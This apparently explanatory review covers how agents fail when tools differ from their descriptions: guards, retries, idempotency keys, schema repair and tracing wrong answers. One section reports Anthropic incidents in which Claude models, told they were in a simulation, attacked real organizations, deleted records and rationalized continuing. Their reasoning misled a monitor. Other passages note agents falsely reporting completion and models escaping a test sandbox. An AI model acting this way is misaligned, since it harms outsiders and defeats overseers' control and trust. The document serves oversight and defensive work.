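These figures describe runs with a fault. If a quarter of all runs had one of the original six faults, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. SilentGuard also increased the average time for a run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

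A harness should be more cautious about withholding results that fail a learned check, because the check itself may be wrong. SilentGuard withholds a result only if the failed rule's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%, which requires the rule to have held for at least 98 past results. None of the learned rules in its tests had that much support, so the harness only warned the agent when a result failed one.

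### Why warnings work for some tasks

Warnings helped much more in Panthi and Abdelfattah's study of Outcome Monitors, where they more than doubled the share of ToolMaze tasks that agents completed. The most likely explanation is that the faults there usually stopped the agent from finishing, and another tool could often do the same step. After a warning, agents switched to one of the listed alternatives 48.6% of the time.

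Panthi and Abdelfattah found the same pattern in a simulated online shop. When an order had an impossible status, agents completed 6 of 50 tasks without a warning and 20 of 50 with one. When the payments for an order didn't add up, they completed 35 of 50 with or without a warning. Most of those tasks didn't depend on the faulty total, so a warning could help with few of them.

An agent can report a wrong count and still finish its task. In SilentGuard's catalog, a warning made the agent less confident without giving it a better number, and models tend to report some number rather than none. When the researchers added a list of recovery tools to the warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers didn't increase. The list seems to have made agents more likely to drop the suspect number, but no better at finding the right one.

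The two studies also measured different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, but an agent can complete a task while passing on bad data. In their test with faults based on real incidents, corrupted values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

Warnings can also do harm. On 114 fault-free runs, five tasks were gained and five lost through false alarms and ordinary variation. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate, using the pessimistic ends of their confidence intervals, that warnings would be sure to help on balance only if at least about a third of tasks had a fault.

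### Rejecting a call before it runs

An explicit error can be more useful than a warning or a missing number. The SilentGuard study tested this on nine real services, including the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). For each service, the researchers changed one filter name in the agents' documentation to a name the service was known to ignore.

| Response | Wrong | Correct |
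|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Withhold counts that don't change with the filter's value | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Reject parameters missing from the published list | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| SilentGuard, which includes the parameter check | 21.3% | 69.5% |

Checking parameters against the published list worked as well on its own as all of SilentGuard. It also led to far more correct answers than withholding suspicious counts. The error message listed the allowed parameters, so the agent could usually find the right one and try again.

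Most of the remaining errors came from four services, including NCBI and the preprint archive arXiv, where the filter belongs inside a search string. The list of parameters doesn't explain how to write that string. With SilentGuard, agents still gave wrong answers in 29% to 57% of runs on these services, compared with 0% to 6% on the other five.

When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. SilentGuard's value-swap check reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. The check showed the agent that the filter had no effect, but not which format to use.

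Agents with accurate documentation and no guard correctly answered 92.1% of the questions on the nine services. Correcting the description is therefore the better remedy wherever someone can do it, and the guard limits the damage until then.

### Retrying

Repeating a call helps only if the fault goes away. The SilentGuard study tried sending every call twice and keeping the second result. In ToolMaze, this raised the success rate from 39.9% to 60.4% when the fault affected only the first call, above SilentGuard's 47.6%. When the fault persisted, the rate rose only from 25.6% to 27.0%. On the real services with a wrong filter name, 89.5% of answers were still wrong, because the services ignored the filter both times.

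Sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. Even 0.24 is too many for a payment tool, so a harness should automatically repeat only calls that read data, or writes known to be safe to repeat.

#### Payments and bookings

A failed write is more dangerous than a failed search because the agent may not know whether the action took effect. If a call to `reserve_book` times out, the request may never have reached the server, may still be waiting in a queue, or may have succeeded without the confirmation reaching the agent.

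In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on such cases in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. The instructions said every action should happen exactly once. The table shows how often the frontier models' runs ended with a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation was lost | A timeout or an error | 0.5% |
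| It was still on its way | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Before retrying, the frontier models usually checked whether the action had already happened. That works when only the confirmation is missing. If the request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing, sends it again, and both requests eventually take effect.

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee both that an agent completes a payment within a fixed time and that it never pays twice. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent always completes the task within T minutes if the request was lost. It must then send a second payment within those T minutes. Now suppose the original request was only delayed, and its effect becomes visible after more than T minutes. Until then, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends the second payment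 and the customer pays twice.

Waiting solves the problem if the longest possible delay is known, but few services publish it. A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so repeating a request with the same key has no further effect. When Li made every write accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

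The wording of a tool's description can cause that last mistake. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key but was also shown a second one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called the second an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the valid key. Having the harness attach the keys is safer. In Li's tests, when services accepted keys for every write, a harness that did this achieved the right effects without duplicates in 99% of runs.

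Some tools don't accept keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program between the agent and the tool that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the program tries again only if the result is false. The check has to cover every intended effect, because an invoice may exist but lack its amount. In tests with one small model and two tasks, this approach reduced duplicates, though it can't rule them out without keys. For a large payment, the harness should stop and ask a person if the check returns unknown.

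The overseer also can't rely on the agent's report. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Repairing a call after the interface changes

If a developer renames a parameter, the harness may be able to help the agent correct its call. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tests SchemaShield-Lite, a program that compares each call with the current schema. When the call doesn't fit, the program sends the model the faulty call, the tool's current description and a list of the errors, and prompts it for one correction. If the model didn't name a tool, the program first prompts it to choose one.

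The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on two benchmarks after changes to parameter names, descriptions and the set of available tools. The figures come from one set of runs, so they differ slightly from those of the main experiment.

| Response | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Repeat the request unchanged | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Report that the call was invalid and list the tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
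| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Retrying alone helped little. As with the real research services, agents recovered when the error message specified what to change. In the main experiment, the program fixed 19 of the 22 failures that the changes had caused on the first benchmark and 33 of 45 on the second. It did not break any correct calls.

The benefit varied between models. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and SchemaShield-Lite fixed only 1 of that model's 11 new failures. GPT-4o-mini made few new errors, so there was little to repair.

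SchemaShield-Lite does nothing when a call still fits the schema, even if `language` were to change to mean the cataloger's language. The people-search call with "51-200" would also pass if the schema required only a string. Repair can make a malicious change harder to notice, because it can remove the errors that would have drawn attention to a newly added tool. The paper therefore recommends checking where new tools come from.

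### Repairing a result

A harness could also try to find the right answer itself. In one version of SilentGuard, the harness recalculated a failed count by other methods and released the new number if it passed a check. This seemed to work very well on the six original faults, where 57.3% of answers were correct and only 3.0% were wrong.

Automatic repair was risky on the six new kinds of fault. Over 216 questions, it gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, compared with 41 correct and 53 wrong when the harness withheld failed counts. The 49 additional wrong answers were all repaired counts that the harness had marked as verified.

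Most of the wrong counts came from a fault in which part of the database didn't respond. With this fault, an unguarded harness returned 20 wrong counts out of 36, while one with automatic repair returned 34. The recalculated numbers agreed with one another but were still wrong. A librarian who saw "verified" beside such a number would have less reason to question it than if the harness had done nothing. A harness that repairs results should label them as recalculated and say which check they passed.

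### Repairing code that uses the tool

Saved skills and scripts may also need repair after a tool changes. A repaired script can run without errors, pass a simple test and still give wrong results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), using 73 small programs and 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` add decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those already stored in a ledger. A test with whole numbers wouldn't reveal the difference.

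For each program, the researchers assembled a set of possible repairs from documented pieces of code. They ran every repair and used hidden tests to decide which were correct. A check with ordinary inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release notes to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%. The check still rejected 1.0% of the correct repairs, the same as before.

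The expected output for each added input came from running the old program on the old version of the software, so it didn't depend on a model's judgment of the right answer. Adding up to three inputs from GPT-5.6 Luna, which saw the release notes and the requirements but not the program, reduced the share of accepted wrong repairs to 7.0%. When the researchers asked Luna which old outputs still mattered and dropped the inputs it marked as irrelevant, the share rose to 15.7%, because those inputs were often the ones that revealed the change.

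Chen and colleagues also let models write whole programs. Some of these programs ran without errors but were wrong, and the table shows how many of those passed each check.

| Model that wrote the program | Ordinary inputs | With the added input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

A stronger model's rare mistakes may be harder to catch, though Luna's figures are uncertain because it wrote only 23 wrong programs. The models' own tests were a poor substitute. The tests gpt-oss-20b wrote rejected 65% of its correct programs because the model had predicted the wrong outputs.

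An overseer can use the same method for the library's monthly report. After `language` begins to require three-letter codes, the test should include a language filter and compare the result with a count from before the change. A test that counts all astronomy books would pass even if the filter were still broken. The old version of a hosted tool may no longer be available, so the overseer needs saved results for records that haven't changed since.

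### Correcting the description

If the tool works as its developer intended, the lasting fix is to correct its description. A small addition can be enough. In the people-search tests by Li and colleagues, agents stopped using invalid department names once the schema listed the accepted values. If the developer doesn't supply the missing information, an overseer can try to infer it from the tool's behavior.

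Several systems automate this. *ZhuLong* (2026) is an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software, whose documentation often omits limits on parameters and the form of results. Before the agent starts, the system experiments with each function in a sandbox and adds the findings to the documentation. ToolObserver, from *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), can start with no documentation at all. An agent tries the tools, a separate model looks for patterns in the records of these trials and revises the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions.

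*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) extracts rules from records of successful and failed runs, then uses the improved descriptions to train a model that can write descriptions for unfamiliar tools. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), an older system called DRAFT explores a tool and rewrites its documentation until further changes become redundant.

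These methods learn most easily from failures that produce an error or an odd result. If `count_records` ignores the value "Polish" and returns 9,480, the call looks successful in the record, and a model could conclude that "Polish" is a valid value. Results from the experiments therefore need the same checks as ordinary results, such as comparing the count with and without the filter.

A description based on behavior may also record a bug as though it were a feature. "The tool ignores the language filter" is useful to an agent now, but the bug should also be reported to the developer, and the sentence will be wrong once the developer fixes the filter. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* credits DRAFT with keeping documentation in step with changes to the tools, but DRAFT can do this only while someone keeps running it. ZhuLong explores each function once, so its notes can go out of date. Each rewritten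 description should include the date and the calls it is based on, so that the overseer can repeat the calls after an update.

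## When an agent is told it is in a simulation and it is not

An agent's instructions can also be wrong about the whole setting its tools work in. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although their tools could reach the internet. The models then broke into outside organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents on July 30. On September 9, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth and revised the company's explanation.

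### The four incidents

The models were taking tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a computer belonging to a fictional company. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left a route to the internet open, and neither company noticed. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

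| Model | How it described the outside systems | Consequences | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | 15 outside systems installed a harmful software package it had published, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | It entered one outside system and downloaded files | It stopped by itself |
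| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | It downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | In the most aggressive run, the system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It changed a system's settings and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |

In all of these incidents except the one with Mythos 5, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach or solve its assigned target.

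### What the models could have noticed

Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet, including genuine security certificates, a working payment page and protection against automated sign-ups. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. When outside security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

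The models also had some reason to think the setting was artificial. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, and the fictional company in the Opus 4.7 runs shared its name with a real website. The internal research model ran its own tests and found that a well-known public storage site was missing and that some replies came implausibly fast.

To see whether the models had misread the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output by itself to a separate copy of the same model. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was testing its surroundings.

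The copies saw the outputs without the earlier context, so part of this gap may come from reasonable trust in the prompt. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that the setting is simulated, and each sign of reality is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, the probability that the setting is real rises from 1% to 9% after one sign, 50% after two and 91% after three. A good simulation would reproduce many signs together, so the probability should still rise, but more slowly.

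Mythos 5's answers moved in the other direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881 and was near zero when the model published the package. The prompt's false statement had not changed, so the model's trust in it can't easily explain the drop.

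### Where models stopped and where they went on

The internal research model stopped when it recognized the name of a real company, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when researchers replaced the company's name with a made-up one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real.

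The problem with Opus 4.7 was instead that it often said it had permission to access the company's system. In follow-up questions, it said this 75% of the time, and 89% of the time it said that the company was real. Adding a business registration record to make the company look more real therefore had almost no effect. In reruns, the model accessed the system 67% of the time with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

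The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up by using the command for ending the task. A fault in the harness kept the command from working, and the model tried it seven more times. The model's environment had been described to it incorrectly, and an ordinary tool mismatch removed the safest way out.

### Reruns of the worst case

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. Its researchers restarted the model from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the preceding tool output, or inserted a new one, to make the setting look more real or more artificial. The model then took five turns while another Claude model simulated its tools.

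At action 67, the realistic evidence raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the edits. At action 58 the share was between 74% and 89%, and neither kind of evidence changed it significantly.

Only an unambiguous statement kept the model from publishing the package by the original route. When a tool output said that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published it that way. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

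In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model in a user message to interact only with systems named in its task. They varied how many turns the model took between this reminder and the point at which it could act.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction within a few turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

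The researchers also challenged the model when it admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which is already a high risk of attacking strangers for a test score. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

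Each rerun started from a record that already contained the model's earlier decisions, so some of the behavior may come from the model continuing its earlier pattern. Language models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check them all by hand.

### Two explanations from the same company

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information and had, arguably reasonably, treated real systems as simulated. In September, the company instead faulted the models for biased reasoning, which favored conclusions that let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

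The July explanation explains how the harm became possible, since a sealed network would have kept the models from reaching outsiders. It also fits the reruns in which a blunt correction stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it described as real, or why Mythos 5 continued after saying its target might be real.

Other models' responses to the same record also count against the July explanation. Given the same false briefing, Mythos 5 held back at action 67 in about 23% of its single-turn reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of theirs. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it continued the internal research model's record, so the newer models were not safer everywhere.

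In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a similar test, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's setup also had faults, including a prompt that in some runs wrongly implied there was no permitted solution.

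The September explanation fits more of the evidence, but it does not establish what caused the bias. Training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also left out some training tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure, and now considers this a mistake. Tests of the models' internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express.

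### Why checks on tools and results miss the problem

Suppose the library tells its agent that it is working in a test copy of the catalog, where reservations have no effect, but someone has connected `reserve_book` to the live system. The agent reserves 50 books as practice, and 50 borrowers receive emails about books they never requested. The tool's code and each call match its description, every confirmation is correct and in the right format, and the counts add up.

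Schema validation and the count identity would both pass, because the false statement is about which system the tool acts on. Before allowing any reservations, the overseer could test that statement by having the agent's tools look up a marked record that exists only in the test copy. If the record is missing, the agent may be connected to the live catalog.

### Testing the boundary and planning for a mistake

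If a setting is supposed to have no internet access, the overseer can check this by setting up a server on the internet and trying to contact it from inside the setting. Every attempt should fail, and the server's log should stay empty. The overseer has to run the test from every machine the agent might reach. The internal research model got to the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test from only the model's own machine could have missed that route.

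Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying the network configuration before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt could reveal an unknown flaw in a correctly configured boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through such a flaw.

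Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't. The internal research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, so a check at the start of a long run may not be enough.

The wording of the prompt can limit the damage if the boundary test misses something. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the first wording still applies, while the second becomes false and encourages the agent to explain away what it finds. The prompt should also tell the agent how to respond if the setting looks real, for example by stopping, reporting the evidence and waiting for a person.

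The agent also needs a working way to stop. In reruns where the internal research model could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was offline. Given what happened to Opus 4.6, the overseer should test the command for ending the task before the run.

An instruction may lose its effect during a long task, so the harness should also be able to end the run. The agent's reasoning may mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For a sealed environment, a simpler rule would be to end the run at the first successful connection to a public address,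 whatever the agent has written about it.

That rule can't work when the agent needs the internet, so the harness has to restrict which addresses and actions it allows. AISI tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### When an agent doubts an accurate briefing

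An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a real setting as a test despite having information that it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this with a simulated replay of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real software maintainer. To the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

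When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly said not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Asking an agent whether it understands its setting is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

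Some of the model's arguments were plainly weak. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for coding agents, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that during ordinary use, some models also say they are in a simulation.

Tests of this error are hard to interpret because the tests are themselves simulated, so a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said the setting was simulated. The test can't show whether they would make the same judgment about a real system.

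### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began looking for incidents on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access and identified three incidents on July 24. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

This first review, which used an AI agent to search the records, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization it had asked to investigate. They contained the fourth incident, from January.

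The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search depended less on people's assumptions about which environments were sealed, but its second stage still relied on a model's judgment, and the Mythos 5 record had already misled one model acting as a monitor.

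## How people overseeing agents find and trace a mismatch

Anthropic found its four incidents by searching records of past runs. An overseer who wants to trace a wrong answer needs records detailed enough to repeat the tool call that led to it.

### What to record for each call

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The tool's version and the description the model saw | Whether the agent worked from an old copy |
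| The arguments as the model wrote them | Whether the model asked for the right thing |
| The arguments as the tool received them | Whether the harness changed the call |
| The raw result, including any error text | Whether the tool answered the request |
| The agent's readable reasoning and its final answer | Whether the agent had doubts that it kept from the user |

OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, has standard fields for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make recording the full messages optional, so an overseer should check that it is turned on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports include the tool's version and its instructions, with links to archived copies from the time of the incident. Archived copies are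 useful because the documentation may have been corrected since then.

Logs usually don't record the arguments that the tool actually received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex ran on developers' Windows computers. Each command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them can alter it. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text, compared with none on Linux. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error 80.7% of the time.

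Someone who reads only the log is likely to blame the model for these failures. Yang and colleagues gave 102 failures to a model acting as judge, which attributed 97 of them to the agent's model. The path between the model and the program had caused 56, according to human reviewers and further tests. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is old, but a newer one would still lack the information missing from the log.

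### Patterns that suggest a mismatch

Simple counts can show an overseer which records to read first.

| Pattern | Possible mismatch | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More empty results | The tool no longer recognizes a common value | Users are asking about rarer subjects |
| Repeated calls with small changes | The agent can't find a form that the tool accepts | The service had a short outage |
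| An unexplained change of tool | The usual tool has started to fail | Another tool has a more attractive description |
| The same count for different filters | The tool is ignoring a filter | Two small counts happen to match |

The overseer needs to know what is normal for each tool. Suppose the usual share of catalog searches that find nothing is 5%, and the agent makes 200 searches a day. If the searches are independent, 20 or more empty results would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so such a day is worth investigating.

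Repeated calls are a less reliable sign, and their absence is weak evidence that a tool works. Yang and colleagues attributed 306 failures with explicit error messages to altered commands, and agents retried after 192 (63%) of them. Agents retried far less often after the error-free empty results that Li and colleagues studied.

Identical counts are stronger evidence. SilentGuard, the harness from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, makes extra calls to look for them, but an overseer can also search old records for them without making extra calls. The evidence is strongest when the matching counts are large, as in the people-search example.

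### Silent failures in one running system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. It collected notes, wrote digests and sent them to its owner. It had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. These failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

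| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the development and live computers | 1 | A monitoring script stopped for seven days because of text it couldn't process |
| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors that disappeared or lost their cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
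| A model that turned bad input into false statements | 4 | An error page became a news analysis |
| Missing setup steps or blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Most of these were not mismatches between a tool and its description, but one came close. The agent used its file tool to save some notes as `HEARTBEAT.md`, which it treated as an ordinary filename. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to send a fixed acknowledgment when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the acknowledgment from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours.

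#### The error page that became a news analysis

A nightly job used a language model to extract themes from about 290 notes, then asked a model to find connections among them. One night, a malformed character in a note cut a request short, and the server returned an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job's logging function wrote this message to the same output stream as the extracted themes, so the program saved it as a theme.

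The second model received error messages instead of news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to the company that hosts AI models. There was no such crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the owner in a routine digest. The most important fix was a single code change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate stream. A record of the raw results would have shown the error messages where they entered the data.

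#### Who noticed

People reading the output were the first to catch about 70% of the silent failures, typically because a digest looked shallow or an analysis never arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a problem that a test caught early would never have become a silent failure.

Wu also examined whether the 827 checks and their predecessors could have caught the first 15 incidents. They would have prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. After Wu added new checks, they blocked at least half of the ways each of 13 incidents (87%) could recur. Automated checks were therefore good at stopping known failures from recurring, but catching new failures mostly required a reader.

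These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the 70% is an estimate. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system and classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also drafted the paper. The study includes only failures that someone eventually found and explained, so it may miss the ones that went unnoticed longest.

### Where faults in MCP tools lie

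Two studies from 2026 sorted reported faults in MCP servers. One of them, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh), examined 407 resolved bug reports and assigned them 419 labels.

| Location of the fault | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The server's tools | 31.7% | A tool logs success but ignores a parameter |
| The connection to the agent's application | 28.6% | The application starts the server with the wrong settings |
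| The server's own setup | 27.5% | An update to a software library breaks the server |
| Documentation | 6.9% | An example configuration is wrong |
| Ordinary programming | 5.3% | A typing error crashes the server |

Only 17 labels, or 4%, concerned the language model or its provider. They included invented commands and calls with outdated parameters.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) examines 833 discussions of faults that occurred while servers were running. Tool faults were the largest group, at 23.0%. In one kind, results are lost or damaged on the way back, including calls that report success after the tool has failed. Of the 55 developers surveyed, 67% had encountered this kind of fault. In one case, a note-taking server found the right notes when a path contained a hyphen but silently returned nothing when it contained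 an underscore.

These shares are useful as a checklist, but they don't give the odds that a given wrong answer comes from the tool or the model. Both studies used public bug reports about servers, so they miss faults that nobody noticed and probably undercount model errors. Over half of the labels in the first study concerned the server's setup or its connection to the application, and comparing the tool's description with its code would usually not reveal such problems. Taraghi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a server by starting it exactly as the agent's application does. They also advise including the versions, the launch command, the settings with secrets removed and the failing result in each bug report.

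### Tracing a wrong answer

Once a wrong answer turns up, the overseer can narrow down its cause in four steps:

1. Repeat the exact call outside the agent, first through the same harness and then directly.
2. Compare the call and its result with the tool's current description.
3. Compare the current description with the copy that the agent held.
4. Give the same task and context to other models, and see which call each one makes.

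If the direct call works but the call through the harness doesn't, the fault lies between the harness and the tool. Testing only the direct call can miss such a fault. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a replay that bypassed one part of the path detected only 51 of the 137 failures that the path had caused. One fault can also hide another. On a path with two faults, repairing the first fixed 31 of 69 failed tasks, and the other 38 worked only after both repairs, so the overseer should repeat the call after each repair.

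If a tool writes data or makes payments, repeating the call could repeat the damage. Yang and colleagues avoided this by replacing the program at the end of the path with one that only reported what it had received. An overseer could do the same with `reserve_book` to see, without reserving anything, which date reaches the tool.

The overseer's own diagnostic programs can fail silently too. In Wu's longest incident, which lasted 60 days, macOS blocked a backup because the backup job lacked permission to use the disk. The same restriction blocked the programs Wu used to investigate. They returned nothing, and Wu's system recorded the empty results as normal. Before trusting an empty result from a replay, the overseer should make a call known to return something.

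#### When a replay differs from the original

A replay may give a different result because the data has changed, because the fault comes and goes, or because the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found an incomplete saved state in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 moments in the middle of tasks and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. The saved state did not include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls would fail. Saving that position removed every difference.

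Before changing the description or the model, the overseer should check that an unchanged replay matches the original record, because replays can agree with each other and still differ from that record.

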